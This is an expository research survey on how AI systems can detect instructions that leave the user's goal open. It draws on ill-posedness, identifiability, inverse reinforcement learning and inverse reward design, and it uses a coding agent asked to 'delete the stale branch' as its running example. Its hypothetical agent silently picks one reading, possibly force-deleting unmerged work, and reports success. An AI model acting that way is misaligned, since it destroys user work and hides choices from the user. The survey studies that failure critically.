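# Can AI systems detect when an instruction underdetermines the intended goal?

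## What it means for an instruction to leave the goal open

An instruction underdetermines its goal when several goals fit everything the user said and everything the system can read, but call for different actions. Mathematicians and statisticians have long studied similar problems, using terms such as "ill-posed" and "unidentifiable". The problem now matters in practice for AI because language models work as agents that run commands and change files for users, so a wrong guess about the goal can do damage before anyone reads a reply.

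Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "delete the stale branch". A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, which stores a software project's files and their history. This repository has two stale branches. One is merged, meaning that the project's main line already contains all of its work. The other contains work that exists nowhere else. *Viewing branches in your repository*, a help page from the code-hosting service GitHub, defines a stale branch as one with no commits (saved changes) in the last three months. The definition doesn't depend on merging, so both branches qualify. The manual for Git, the program that manages the branches, lists one option that deletes a branch only if it is fully merged and another that forces the deletion. Deleting the merged branch does little harm, but forcing the deletion of the other can destroy work.

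At least three goals fit the request. The user may be tidying up and want the merged branch gone. They may have given up on the experiment in the unmerged branch and want that branch gone. Or they may want every inactive branch gone and have forgotten that there are two. The word "the" suggests that they had a single branch in mind, but not which one. These are the compatible goals, and they need not be equally likely. Most people would probably guess that the user means the merged branch. How likely each goal is matters a great deal when a system decides whether to ask, but the instruction stays open as long as more than one goal fits.

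If the agent deletes the merged branch and reports that the job is done, it has made a silent choice, because it acted on one compatible goal without telling the user about the others. The choice may well be right. The agent could instead flag the gap by asking which branch the user means, or by deleting the merged one and adding that it left a second stale branch alone because of its unmerged work. It could also hold off. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up an answer, sorts responses in much the same way, into Unaware, Assume and Ask. However, "Unaware" describes the agent's state, while a silent choice depends only on what the agent tells the user. An agent that notices both branches in its working notes, picks one and reports success has still chosen silently.

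Whether the instruction is open depends as much on the repository as on the words. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together do not fix a unique sequence of intended actions. If the repository had only one stale branch, the same four words would make clear which branch to delete. A detector that reads only the instruction will therefore miss ambiguity that comes from the repository.

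### Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out what makes a mathematical problem well-posed. In the usual form of the definition, given by Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Schönlieb and Shumaylov write about inverse problems, which involve working back from measurements to whatever produced them, as a CT scanner does when it builds an image of the body from X-ray readings. Interpreting an instruction is similar, because the system has to work back from the user's words to the goal that produced them.

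Equations in two unknowns can show each failure. The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + *y* = 3 have no common solution, and the single equation *x* + *y* = 2 has infinitely many. The pair *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001 has exactly one solution, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, but it is unstable, because changing 2.001 to 2.002 moves it to *x* = 0 and *y* = 2. The condition number of this pair, which limits how many times larger a relative error in the data can become in the solution, is about 4,000.

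For instructions, existence fails when the requests contradict each other, as in "delete the stale branch and leave every branch in place". Real contradictions are usually less obvious, with one request in the user's message and the other in a project rule the user wrote months ago. In Schönlieb and Shumaylov's example of non-existence, there are more measurements than unknowns, and noise leaves no value that fits them all. Uniqueness fails when several goals are compatible with the instruction, as in the stale-branch case.

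Stability fails when a rewording that keeps the meaning changes the action. Suppose a user means the same thing by "delete the stale branch" and "remove the old branch". If the agent deletes the merged branch in response to the first and the unmerged one in response to the second, something is wrong, even if each wording seemed clear to the agent. This part of the translation is looser than the rest because sentences, unlike numbers, have no agreed measure of distance. Some tiny edits should change the action, such as changing "merged" to "unmerged". The condition therefore has to be limited to rewordings that keep the meaning, and somebody has to judge which ones do. Stability also depends on the system, not only the instruction, because one agent may treat two paraphrases alike where another does not.

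Other authors have applied Hadamard's terms outside mathematics, sometimes imprecisely. Li (2026), in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, translates all three conditions. Non-uniqueness becomes incompatible theories that fit the same observations, and instability becomes a conclusion that changes when a researcher filters the data slightly differently. But Li classifies an economic model with infinitely many fitting parameter values as a case of non-existence, although by Hadamard's definition it fails uniqueness. The distinction matters for instructions because the user has to give something up to resolve a contradiction but add something to settle an open goal. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, call a question to a language model "ill-posed" if it has either no valid answer or several plausible ones, a definition that omits stability.

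### Identifiability

Statisticians have a sharper term for the uniqueness condition. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, start from a forward mapping, a function that takes each candidate model of the world to the evidence it would produce. The model is identifiable if this mapping is one-to-one, so that no two candidates produce the same evidence. With goals in place of models, write Θ for the set of candidate goals and *F*(θ) for the evidence that a user with goal θ would give, counting both their words and the context. The goal is identifiable within Θ if

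*F*(θ₁) = *F*(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂.

One user may want the merged branch deleted, and another the unmerged branch. If both would type "delete the stale branch" into the same repository, *F* maps both goals to the same evidence, and no agent, however capable, can tell from that evidence which goal the user has. The definition also applies to a function of the goal, such as the right action. The right action can be identifiable even when the full goal is not, if the goals consistent with the evidence differ only in ways that do not affect what to do now.

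An instruction is underdetermined only relative to a stated set of goals, Θ. If Θ were unrestricted, every instruction would be underdetermined, because anyone can invent another goal that fits the words but calls for a different action. For example, the user might want the branch deleted from their laptop but not from the server. If a system's Θ omits the user's actual goal, the system may find a unique answer that is wrong.

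Statistical identifiability also assumes more evidence than a single instruction provides. In Maclaren and Nicholson's setting, the evidence is a whole probability distribution, as if one had unlimited data. Suppose users who want the merged branch deleted type "delete the stale branch" nine times in ten, while users who want the abandoned experiment deleted type it six times in ten and otherwise give the branch's name. The goals are identifiable in the statistical sense because the two distributions differ. But an agent that receives the phrase once can't rule out either goal, although the phrase raises the odds that the user means the merged branch.

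A one-to-one mapping also does not guarantee a reliable answer. Maclaren and Nicholson call a problem "estimable" only if it meets all three of Hadamard's conditions. They show that an identifiable quantity can fail to be estimable because the mapping from evidence back to answer may be discontinuous. The *x* = 0, *y* = 2 problem has this flaw, since it has a unique solution but a tiny error in the evidence leads to a different one.

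### Ambiguity, missing information, model uncertainty and permissive goals

People mix up four things when they discuss unclear instructions. An instruction is ambiguous when its words allow more than one reading. "The stale branch" is ambiguous in a repository with two stale branches. The word "stale" can itself be ambiguous, since GitHub uses it for a branch with no commits in three months, while some people use it for any branch that has served its purpose.

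Information is missing when the instruction's meaning is clear but the agent lacks a fact or requirement it needs to act correctly. If the user had named the unmerged branch, the request would be clear, but whether to delete the branch might still depend on whether a colleague needs the work, which the message doesn't indicate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this kind of gap. It describes a problem by its variables, the constraints among them, the values observed so far and a target variable. The target is *known* if it has the same value in every assignment that satisfies the constraints and observations. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified. In the paper's guessing-game example, learning that an animal can swim leaves both a penguin and a dolphin possible.

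Huang and colleagues also argue that missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity. They say the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in the request, while nothing in it shows that a fact is missing, so a model can assume a value and answer confidently. This seems generally right. The stale branch example is a partial exception, because the wording looks ordinary and the competing readings appear only once the agent lists the branches.

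Research papers do not agree on where the line runs:

- *QuestBench* (2025), a set of reasoning problems with a fact removed, reserves "underspecification" for cases where the user has not supplied enough information, and sets ambiguity aside. It points out that users may not know what the model lacks.
- *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks for agents, separates the two by their consequences. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but potentially complete answer, whereas an underspecified request is unsolvable until the agent gets the missing information.
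- *AM-Bench* (2026) crosses the distinction with another one. Its tasks can be ambiguous or incomplete about the goal, the context or the constraints, which makes six conditions.
- *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats lexical and referential ambiguity as a type of underspecification, next to queries that lack an expected component.

A figure for how well models detect "underspecification" means little unless the reader knows which of these definitions produced it. By the criterion in *LHAW*, the stale branch is a case of ambiguity because the agent can finish the job under any reading, so if it picks one without saying so, the result looks like success. Huang and colleagues hold that the missing information is about the case and not the user's intent, yet *AM-Bench* has a condition in which information about the goal itself is absent. Both ambiguity and missing information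 can make an instruction underdetermined, but neither always does. For example, a pun in a request is ambiguous but may not change what the agent should do.

Model uncertainty, by contrast, is a property of the system. It is the spread in a model's own answers, and it can come from the model's limits. Jiang and colleagues credit Cole and others (2023) with separating uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the question. If an agent is asked which of the two branches received a commit most recently, the repository's history fixes the answer, but a weak model may still give different answers on different attempts. The opposite mismatch is probably more dangerous. A model may pick the merged branch every time because its training gave it a strong tendency to do so, even though the instruction leaves the choice open.

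Finally, a goal can permit many outputs without being open. "Write a poem" has many good answers, but if the user would be happy with any of them, the goal is not open. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks by the kind of variety a user would want in the answers. One of their examples is "Name one Spanish-speaking country". They place it in a category with "underspecified" in its name, but note that they use the word loosely. The user wants any one of several countries, so there is a single goal with several ways to meet it. Another example asks for the roll of an imaginary die, where the user wants the answer to vary. A detector that only counted different outputs would wrongly flag both instructions as open.

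A request for a poem can leave the goal open if the user has a purpose they didn't state. Someone who needs a poem to read at a funeral would reject most poems that would please someone writing a birthday card, even if both made the same request. An output that serves one goal compatible with the request can therefore fail another. The goal is permissive rather than open if the user would accept the alternatives, and an agent often has to guess whether they would.

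### Inconsistency, underdetermination and contextual insufficiency

In *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks*, Jakovác and Telcs (October 2026) classify ill-posed tasks by what is wrong with them. They write a task as (*C*, *G*, *U*, Γ), where the context *C* is the set of distinctions the representation can express, *G* contains the given facts, *U* contains the unknowns, and Γ contains the constraints a solution must satisfy.

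A task is inconsistent if no assignment of values to the unknowns satisfies Γ. It is underdetermined if at least two assignments satisfy Γ and differ in a way that is relevant to the task. In the paper's example of underdetermination, B is next to A, C is next to B, and the question is whether A is next to C. The task leaves open whether "next to" carries over from neighbour to neighbour and whether it works in both directions, so "yes" and "no" both fit. If we add a rule that "next to" does carry over, and also state that C is not next to A, the task becomes inconsistent, because the rule makes C next to A.

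The phrase "relevant to the task" excludes trivial differences from the definition. Jakovác and Telcs prove that merging solutions that differ only in irrelevant respects loses nothing, provided that no constraint distinguishes between them. For example, an agent could delete a branch from the command line or through a website. If the user cares only that the branch is gone, the two plans count as one solution.

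Contextual insufficiency occurs when the task the user has in mind needs a distinction that the representation cannot express. Jakovác and Telcs mention a task that requires distances when the representation records only which objects are adjacent. More facts about adjacency will not help, so the representation has to change. The coding agent would face this problem if its tool showed branch names and commit dates but nothing about merging. If the user wanted the branch whose work was already merged into the main line, the agent could not express that goal, let alone check which branch met it.

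Inconsistency and underdetermination are properties of the formal task, so a system can in principle find them by examining its own representation. Jakovác and Telcs stress that a system can find contextual insufficiency only by comparing that representation with what the task means outside it. For example, if the same tool has a rule that "the stale branch" refers to the branch with the oldest last commit, the task has exactly one solution and passes both formal checks, even if that branch is the one with the unmerged work.

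## Which goals the evidence can separate, and when the difference matters

The most detailed research on which goals evidence can tell apart is about reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, and a reward function sets its goal by assigning a number to each step. The program looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most total reward. People find it hard to write down a reward function that captures what they want, so inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise.

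In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that this search has far too many solutions. A reward makes a given policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them because it makes every policy equally good. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the zero reward stays consistent with any number of further observations, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

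The zero reward is rarely a plausible explanation, since people usually want something when they act. The harder cases are pairs of plausible rewards that fit the same behaviour. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other pairs lead to different behaviour as soon as circumstances change.

### When the evidence is sufficient

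*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a criterion for whether such differences matter. It treats a data source as a function *f* from a reward function to the data that someone with that reward would produce if the learner could watch forever. For example, *f*(*R*) might be the route that an expert takes through a building. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the two rewards produce the same data, and no learner can use that source to tell them apart. So *f* sorts the possible rewards into groups, and a learner can at best find the right group.

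The intended use of the reward is a second function, *g*. If the plan is to send a robot into some building, *g*(*R*) is the best policy there. This function also sorts the rewards into groups, and confusing two rewards in the same group does no harm because they give the same result. The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

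A single pair that produces the same data and calls for different policies is enough to break the guarantee.

The criterion implies that if the original data cannot separate two goals, nothing computed from the data, such as a summary, can separate them either. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone if each separates some rewards that the other does not.

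### A delivery robot in two buildings

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a lobby to an office, and can leave the lobby through a corridor or a laboratory. In building A, the corridor opens onto the office and the lab opens onto a stairwell that leads to the office, so the corridor route takes two moves and the lab route takes three. In building B, the lab opens onto the office and the corridor opens onto the stairwell, so the route lengths are reversed. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each move of delay (a discount factor γ of 0.9).

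The first reward, *R*₁, gives 10 for reaching the office and −4 for entering the lab. Someone might have this reward if they want the parcel delivered but do not want robots near the experiments. In building A, the corridor route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the lab route is worth −4 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.1.

The second, *R*₂, comes from *R*₁ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Shaping assigns each place *s* a number Φ(*s*), the potential, which is zero where the task ends. It then adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Here the potential is 3 in the lobby, 10 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Moving from the lobby into the corridor now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and moving from the corridor to the office earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Entering the lab earns −4 + 0 − 3 = −7. The corridor route is worth 6 and the lab route 1.1, each exactly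 3 less than under *R*₁, so the corridor route is still better, although someone reading the individual rewards might think that the goal was to get into the corridor and that the delivery didn't matter. The added terms cancel along any route except for the potential at the start, so shaping cannot change which route is best in this or any other building.

The third reward, *R*₃, gives 10 for reaching the office and nothing for entering the lab. It fits someone who only wants the parcel to arrive quickly.

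| Reward | A, corridor | A, lab | B, corridor | B, lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R*₁ | 9 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 5 |
| *R*₂ | 6 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 2 |
| *R*₃ | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |

An expert who always takes the best route would use the corridor in building A under all three rewards. These demonstrations are therefore sufficient if the robot will work in building A, but not if it will work in building B, where the best route is through the corridor under *R*₁ and *R*₂ and through the lab under *R*₃. More demonstrations from this expert in building A would not show which route to take in building B.

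### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

An expert who made mistakes would have revealed more. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the expert takes a worse action less often the more reward it loses. At the model's standard setting (an inverse temperature of 1), an expert with *R*₁ would go through the lab in building A on 0.7% of trips, and an expert with *R*₃ on 29%. With enough trips, a learner could tell *R*₁ from *R*₃, but still not from *R*₂, because going through the lab lowers the reward by 4.9 under both *R*₁ and *R*₂.

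Skalse and colleagues work out in general what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the goal. Their comparison data come from a person who sees two routes and says which is better. In the noisy version, the person sometimes picks the worse route, more often when the two are close in value.

| What the learner observes | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
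| The choices of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the reward for steps that no route can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of partial routes | Only the reward for impossible steps |
| Noise-free comparisons of partial routes | The reward for impossible steps, the overall scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the steps' rewards and which of them are zero |

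Comparisons of partial routes can separate even *R*₁ from *R*₂. The learner only has to ask whether moving from the lobby into the corridor is better than moving from the corridor to the office. The answer is no under *R*₁, where these moves earn 0 and 10, and yes under *R*₂, where they earn 6 and 0.

Noisy comparisons determine more than noise-free ones because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two options are, while perfect answers show only which is better. A ranking alone is not enough to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. For example, a person may prefer delivery today to delivery tomorrow, and either to a lost parcel, but this ranking doesn't determine whether to take a shortcut with a 5% chance of losing the parcel. Skalse and colleagues find that, apart from noise-free comparisons, most of the common data sources are sufficient for computing an optimal policy,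 provided the environment stays the same.

A change of environment makes the goal much harder to identify. Even noisy comparisons of partial routes don't determine the reward for steps that were impossible where the data were collected. In building A nobody can walk from the lab straight into the office, so data from building A are consistent with any reward for that step, even −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a large class of data sources, a learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Their proof relies on letting the reward for a step depend on where the step ends. If a designer assumes that it depends only on the current place and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

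### From rewards to instructions

To apply the criterion to instructions, let *f* be the mapping *F* from a user's goal to their words and context, and let *g*(θ) be the correct action. An instruction then meets the criterion if the correct action is identifiable, even if the full goal is not. "Delete the stale branch" fails this test in the repository with two stale branches. But if one user wants the merged branch deleted to tidy the list and another wants it deleted to save disk space, the correct action is the same, so the agent does not need to know which goal the user has.

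The result depends on which action *g* refers to. A careful agent would begin by listing the branches, which is right under every goal compatible with the instruction. The instruction is not sufficient for deleting them, however. This suggests a detector should run again before each consequential step, not only when the message arrives.

Skalse and colleagues judge a data source as a whole, over every pair of rewards. Everyday language always fails that standard, since some messages leave the goal open. But an agent only has to interpret the message it received, so the relevant pairs are those in which both goals fit that message.

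The analogy is weak in two places. First, as already noted for statistical identifiability, the theorems assume unlimited data, but a user sends a single message. In building A, one trip through the corridor by a Boltzmann-rational expert favours *R*₁ over *R*₃ by only 1.4 to 1, and reaching 100 to 1 would take 14 such trips. An agent rarely gets that many messages from one user about the same choice.

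The other weakness, probably more serious, is that nobody knows *f* exactly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of *f* matters even when people only compare pairs of short clips. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones available.

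They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind identify a reward with the right optimal policies. The usual model lacks this guarantee when preferences contain no noise, when routes can differ in length, and when each clip shows a single step. The regret model also better predicted the preferences they collected from people in a simple grid world. So a learner with the wrong model of how people express preferences can learn the wrong reward even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own theorems, which assume that the data come from the process the learner models. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone does not show which model is right, even if the learner favours simple explanations.

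A wrong *f* can reverse how an agent reads an instruction. If the agent assumes that the user knows about both old branches, "the stale branch" suggests that the user considers only one of them stale, presumably the one whose work is finished. But if the user has forgotten about the second branch, the word "the" doesn't imply this.

### Conditions for identifying a task from a prompt

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, take up the language case directly. In their model, a user has a task Θ in mind and writes a prompt *C*. The system turns the prompt into an internal representation *Z*, and the part of the system that does the work has access only to *Z*. They give four conditions for this to go reliably:

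- Objective alignment: the output that is ideal for the user is also the one that the system aims for.
- Task representability: for every task there is a prompt that leads the system to the right output.
- Task identifiability: there is a way of prompting that makes the task fully recoverable from the prompt. Formally, *I*(Θ; *C*) = *H*(Θ), so the information that the prompt carries about the task equals the whole initial uncertainty about it.
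- Information preservation: *I*(Θ; *Z*) = *I*(Θ; *C*), so nothing relevant gets lost when the system rewrites, shortens or encodes the prompt.

The last condition covers cases where the user specified the goal but the model's input no longer includes it. For example, a user may name the branch at the start of a long session, and the software around the model may later replace that part of the conversation with a summary that omits the name.

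Compared with the sufficiency criterion, the identifiability condition is too strict in one way and too weak in another. It is too strict because it requires identifying the whole task, including parts that don't affect the action. In the paper's main example, a patient uses a ten-point scale to report pain whose true severity is between 0 and 1. Each report covers a range of 0.1, so a typical error of about 0.03 remains however good the model is. Mguni and colleagues count every severity as a separate task. But suppose a doctor only has to choose between two drugs and switches to the stronger one at 0.3. Severities from 0.3 up to 0.4 all produce a report of 4, so the report is enough to make the choice. It is not enough only if the threshold falls inside a range, say at 0.35.

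The condition is too weak because it only requires that some way of prompting would work. The repository with two stale branches satisfies it because users can always name the branch they mean, even though the user who typed "delete the stale branch" didn't. Mguni and colleagues' separate definition of "fully revealing" communication is closer to what a detector needs, because it requires the system to infer the right task from every prompt that the user might actually write.

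Their main theorem puts a floor under the error. Take *K* equally likely tasks that together make up a share α of what users want. Assume that no single representation lets the system serve any two of them with an average loss below δ. If *Z* carries at most *B* units of information about which of these tasks it is, the user's expected loss is at least

αδ [1 − (*B* + log 2) / log *K*],

or zero if the bracket is negative. With 1,024 tasks, log *K* is 10 bits. If the representation carries 5 bits, the floor is 0.4αδ, and neither more training nor a larger model can lower it. The assumption about δ does the job of *g* here, since it restricts the theorem to tasks that need different outputs.

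The theorem is about families of tasks and helps little with a single message. With only two goals, log *K* is 1 bit, so the floor is zero even if the prompt carries no information. The agent with two stale branches is in this position, and checking directly whether both goals fit and call for different actions is more useful to it than the bound.

*SkillGen* (2025), a method for building prompts for tasks that take several decisions, includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the informative part of a prompt is enough to identify the task. Because the proof defines "informative" relative to the true task, it supports trimming a prompt that already identifies the task, but someone who doesn't know the task can't use it to check whether a prompt does so.

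### What further evidence adds

Amin and Singh divide the failures of inverse reinforcement learning into two kinds. In representational unidentifiability, two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, as with a change of units. They argue that this kind is superficial, and they include the zero reward in it. In experimental unidentifiability, the rewards lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any observed so far. A learner can remove this kind by observing behaviour in other environments. In the delivery example, watching one perfect trip in building B is enough to separate *R*₁ from *R*₃.

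A learner that can design environments freely needs only a few of them to estimate a person's rewards. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the learner first offers the person direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and halves the list of candidates for the best state each time. It finds the worst state the same way. Then, for every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. For 100 states, the procedure takes about 20 environments to estimate each reward to within 1% of the full range.

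Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control in practice, so they also study a learner that can only add walls to a maze. In their 10 × 10 grid, one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best of many analyses misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They therefore choose each new maze greedily, to rule out as many as possible of the rewards that still fit all the evidence. Computer scientists call this set of remaining candidates the version space.

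With a partly random expert, two environments are usually enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first describe all the rewards that explain one such expert's policy π. They have the form

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)],

where λ measures how random the expert is, E is the average over the places *s*′ where the action may lead, and *v* can be any function of the state. The policy therefore leaves one free number for each state. The terms with *v* are the average effect of potential shaping, which matches the theorem of Skalse and colleagues for this kind of expert. In effect, the learner can't tell whether the expert likes a step for its own sake or for where it leads.

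Observing experts who optimize the same reward under different dynamics or discount factors can distinguish these goals. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough for a particular system of linear equations to have a unique solution. They add that if the system is badly conditioned, the answer will be unstable, violating Hadamard's third condition. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sharpens this result into a necessary and sufficient condition for two such experts to be enough.

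One environment is sometimes enough to identify the expert's reward if the task has a deadline. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Cao and colleagues extended their result. The expert's reward must not change over time, and the learner must know what the final state is worth. At the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward and that known final value, so the learner can infer the actions' relative immediate rewards from the expert's choice. The learner can then use earlier choices to compare rewards across states.

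In a deterministic environment, the reward can be identified if the expert can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within *d* moves, and the task lasts at least *d* + 1 steps. Without an option like waiting, identification can fail. For example, if the expert must alternate between two groups of states, adding *c* to the rewards in one group and subtracting *c*/γ from those in the other cancels out, so the expert's behavior stays the same.

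For an agent that receives instructions, too, evidence from other situations helps only if the compatible goals would have led to different actions there. If a user has tidied ten repositories in which every stale branch was merged, that history doesn't show what the user wants done with unmerged branches. A single case with an unmerged branch may be enough to show this. A clarifying question works like an environment that the learner designs itself, although each question takes the user's time.

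However, Amin, Jiang and Singh note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that even when a human and a machine work on a task together, the reward remains unidentified if there is only one task. They use several tasks to get around this, aiming for the machine to act well on new ones.

### A written reward as evidence

Further evidence is often unavailable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests learning more from what the designer already wrote. It argues that a machine should treat a reward function, which the designer wrote with certain situations in mind, as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of the goal.

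Suppose a designer who had only building A in mind wrote *R*₃, which leaves out the lab and so gives a reward of 0 for entering it. In building A, the robot would have taken the corridor for any lab reward below 0.9, including 0, −4 and −400. The designer had no reason to choose carefully among these values, so the zero is weak evidence about the lab. A robot that takes *R*₃ literally will still cut through the lab in building B. If it knows that the reward was written for building A, it can work out that the lab's value is uncertain and that this uncertainty matters in building B.

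Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a probability model. They assume a designer is more likely to write a reward when the behaviour it produces in the original environment scores higher on the true reward. They then use Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over possible true rewards from the one the designer wrote. The robot samples rewards from that distribution and plans for the worst case among them.

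Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The designer's reward favoured reaching the target and staying off the grass. In the test maps, 5% of squares were lava, which the designer had not thought of. Robots that followed the written reward often drove into the lava, while robots that treated it as evidence of the intended goal mostly avoided the lava. This held even when the robot received only raw sensor readings with no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the robots that followed the written reward. Inferring the intended goal became harder because the behaviour to be explained came from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw readings.

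Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Instructions also reflect the situations their authors had in mind. A project rule to delete branches after 90 days may date from a time when the team merged everything within a week. The rule literally covers an old branch with unmerged work, but the rule's author probably never considered that case.

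The method has three limits. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. The set of candidate rewards also has to include something close to the true one. If the robot encoded terrain only as colour values, the set might contain no simple reward that penalised lava. Finally, the robot in these tests knew its training map exactly, whereas an agent that receives an instruction seldom has a record of the situations that the person who wrote it had in mind.

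### How much the difference matters

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the sufficiency criterion's yes-or-no answer is too coarse, because two rewards may call for different policies even though mistaking one for the other barely reduces performance. They also find the criterion hard to check except in simple cases. They point out that most existing methods silently pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and then treat it as the true one.

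Their alternative starts from the feasible set, which contains all the rewards that fit the feedback. For each option *x*, find the largest loss *L*(*r*, *x*) that it could incur under any reward *r* in the set, and choose the option for which this worst case is smallest. The loss that remains,

min over *x* of max over *r* of *L*(*r*, *x*),

is what they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the learner should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

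In building B, with *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ as the feasible set, taking the corridor loses nothing under the first two rewards and 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 under the third. Going through the lab loses 3.1 under the first two and nothing under the third. If the robot must choose one route, the corridor is the robust choice and the uninformativeness is 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli also allow random policies. Going through the lab 22.5% of the time reduces the worst-case average loss to about 0.7, but someone who wants robots kept out of the lab probably wouldn't want this compromise.

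This measure fits instructions better than the original criterion in one respect. Suppose one user would accept any poem and another wants a sonnet, and both type "write a poem". Their sets of acceptable actions differ, so if *g* returns the whole set, the original criterion fails. But a sonnet satisfies both users, so the uninformativeness is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. In general, the uninformativeness is zero exactly when one action is best under every compatible goal.

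Lazzati and Metelli also show that when the task is to output a reward, the most robust answer may lie outside the feasible set. Hedging over instructions can work similarly. For example, an agent might archive both stale branches instead of deleting either, which avoids a disastrous outcome even though it is nobody's first choice.

A worst-case rule is useful only if the set of goals it considers is sensible. If the feasible set for building B also includes a reward of −400 for entering the lab, the best random policy uses the lab about 0.2% of the time instead of 22.5%. In the delivery example, the expert's behaviour at least rules out rewards that make the corridor terrible, but a short instruction rules out much less. An agent with enough imagination can find a compatible goal that makes any given action catastrophic, including doing nothing, so a worst-case rule over all those goals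 gives no guidance.

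## Exact tests on closed problems

When someone lists every possible goal in advance, a system no longer has to consider an unlimited number of them and can detect an underdetermined instruction by elimination. It keeps the listed goals that fit the evidence, works out what action each one requires, and acts only if they all require the same action.

In symbols, let *H* be the declared set of hypotheses and *E* the evidence. The version space is

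*V*(*E*) = {*h* in *H* : *h* fits *E*}.

For a query *q*, *f*(*h*, *q*) is the answer that would be correct if *h* were true, and *A* is the set of these answers for all surviving hypotheses. The system answers if *A* contains exactly one answer and abstains if it contains two or more. If *A* is empty, the evidence contradicts every hypothesis on the list.

Suppose an agent's harness, the software that supplies its context and runs its tool calls, allows only three readings of "delete the stale branch" in the repository with two stale branches: delete the merged branch, delete the unmerged one, or delete both. The readings differ on each branch, so the agent should ask. If the user then adds that the merged branch can certainly go, that rules out deleting only the unmerged branch. Both remaining readings include deleting the merged branch, so the agent can delete it immediately and has to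 ask only about the unmerged one. The rule therefore applies to each decision separately.

To rule out a wrong answer, the learner must abstain when two surviving hypotheses, *h*₁ and *h*₂, give different answers *a* and *b* to the query. The learner has the same declared set, evidence and query whichever hypothesis is true, so it responds in the same way in both cases. If it answers *a*, it is wrong when *h*₂ is true, and if it answers *b*, it is wrong when *h*₁ is true. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of answering *a* and *b* add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the two cases the learner is right at most half the time.

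### What it costs never to be wrong

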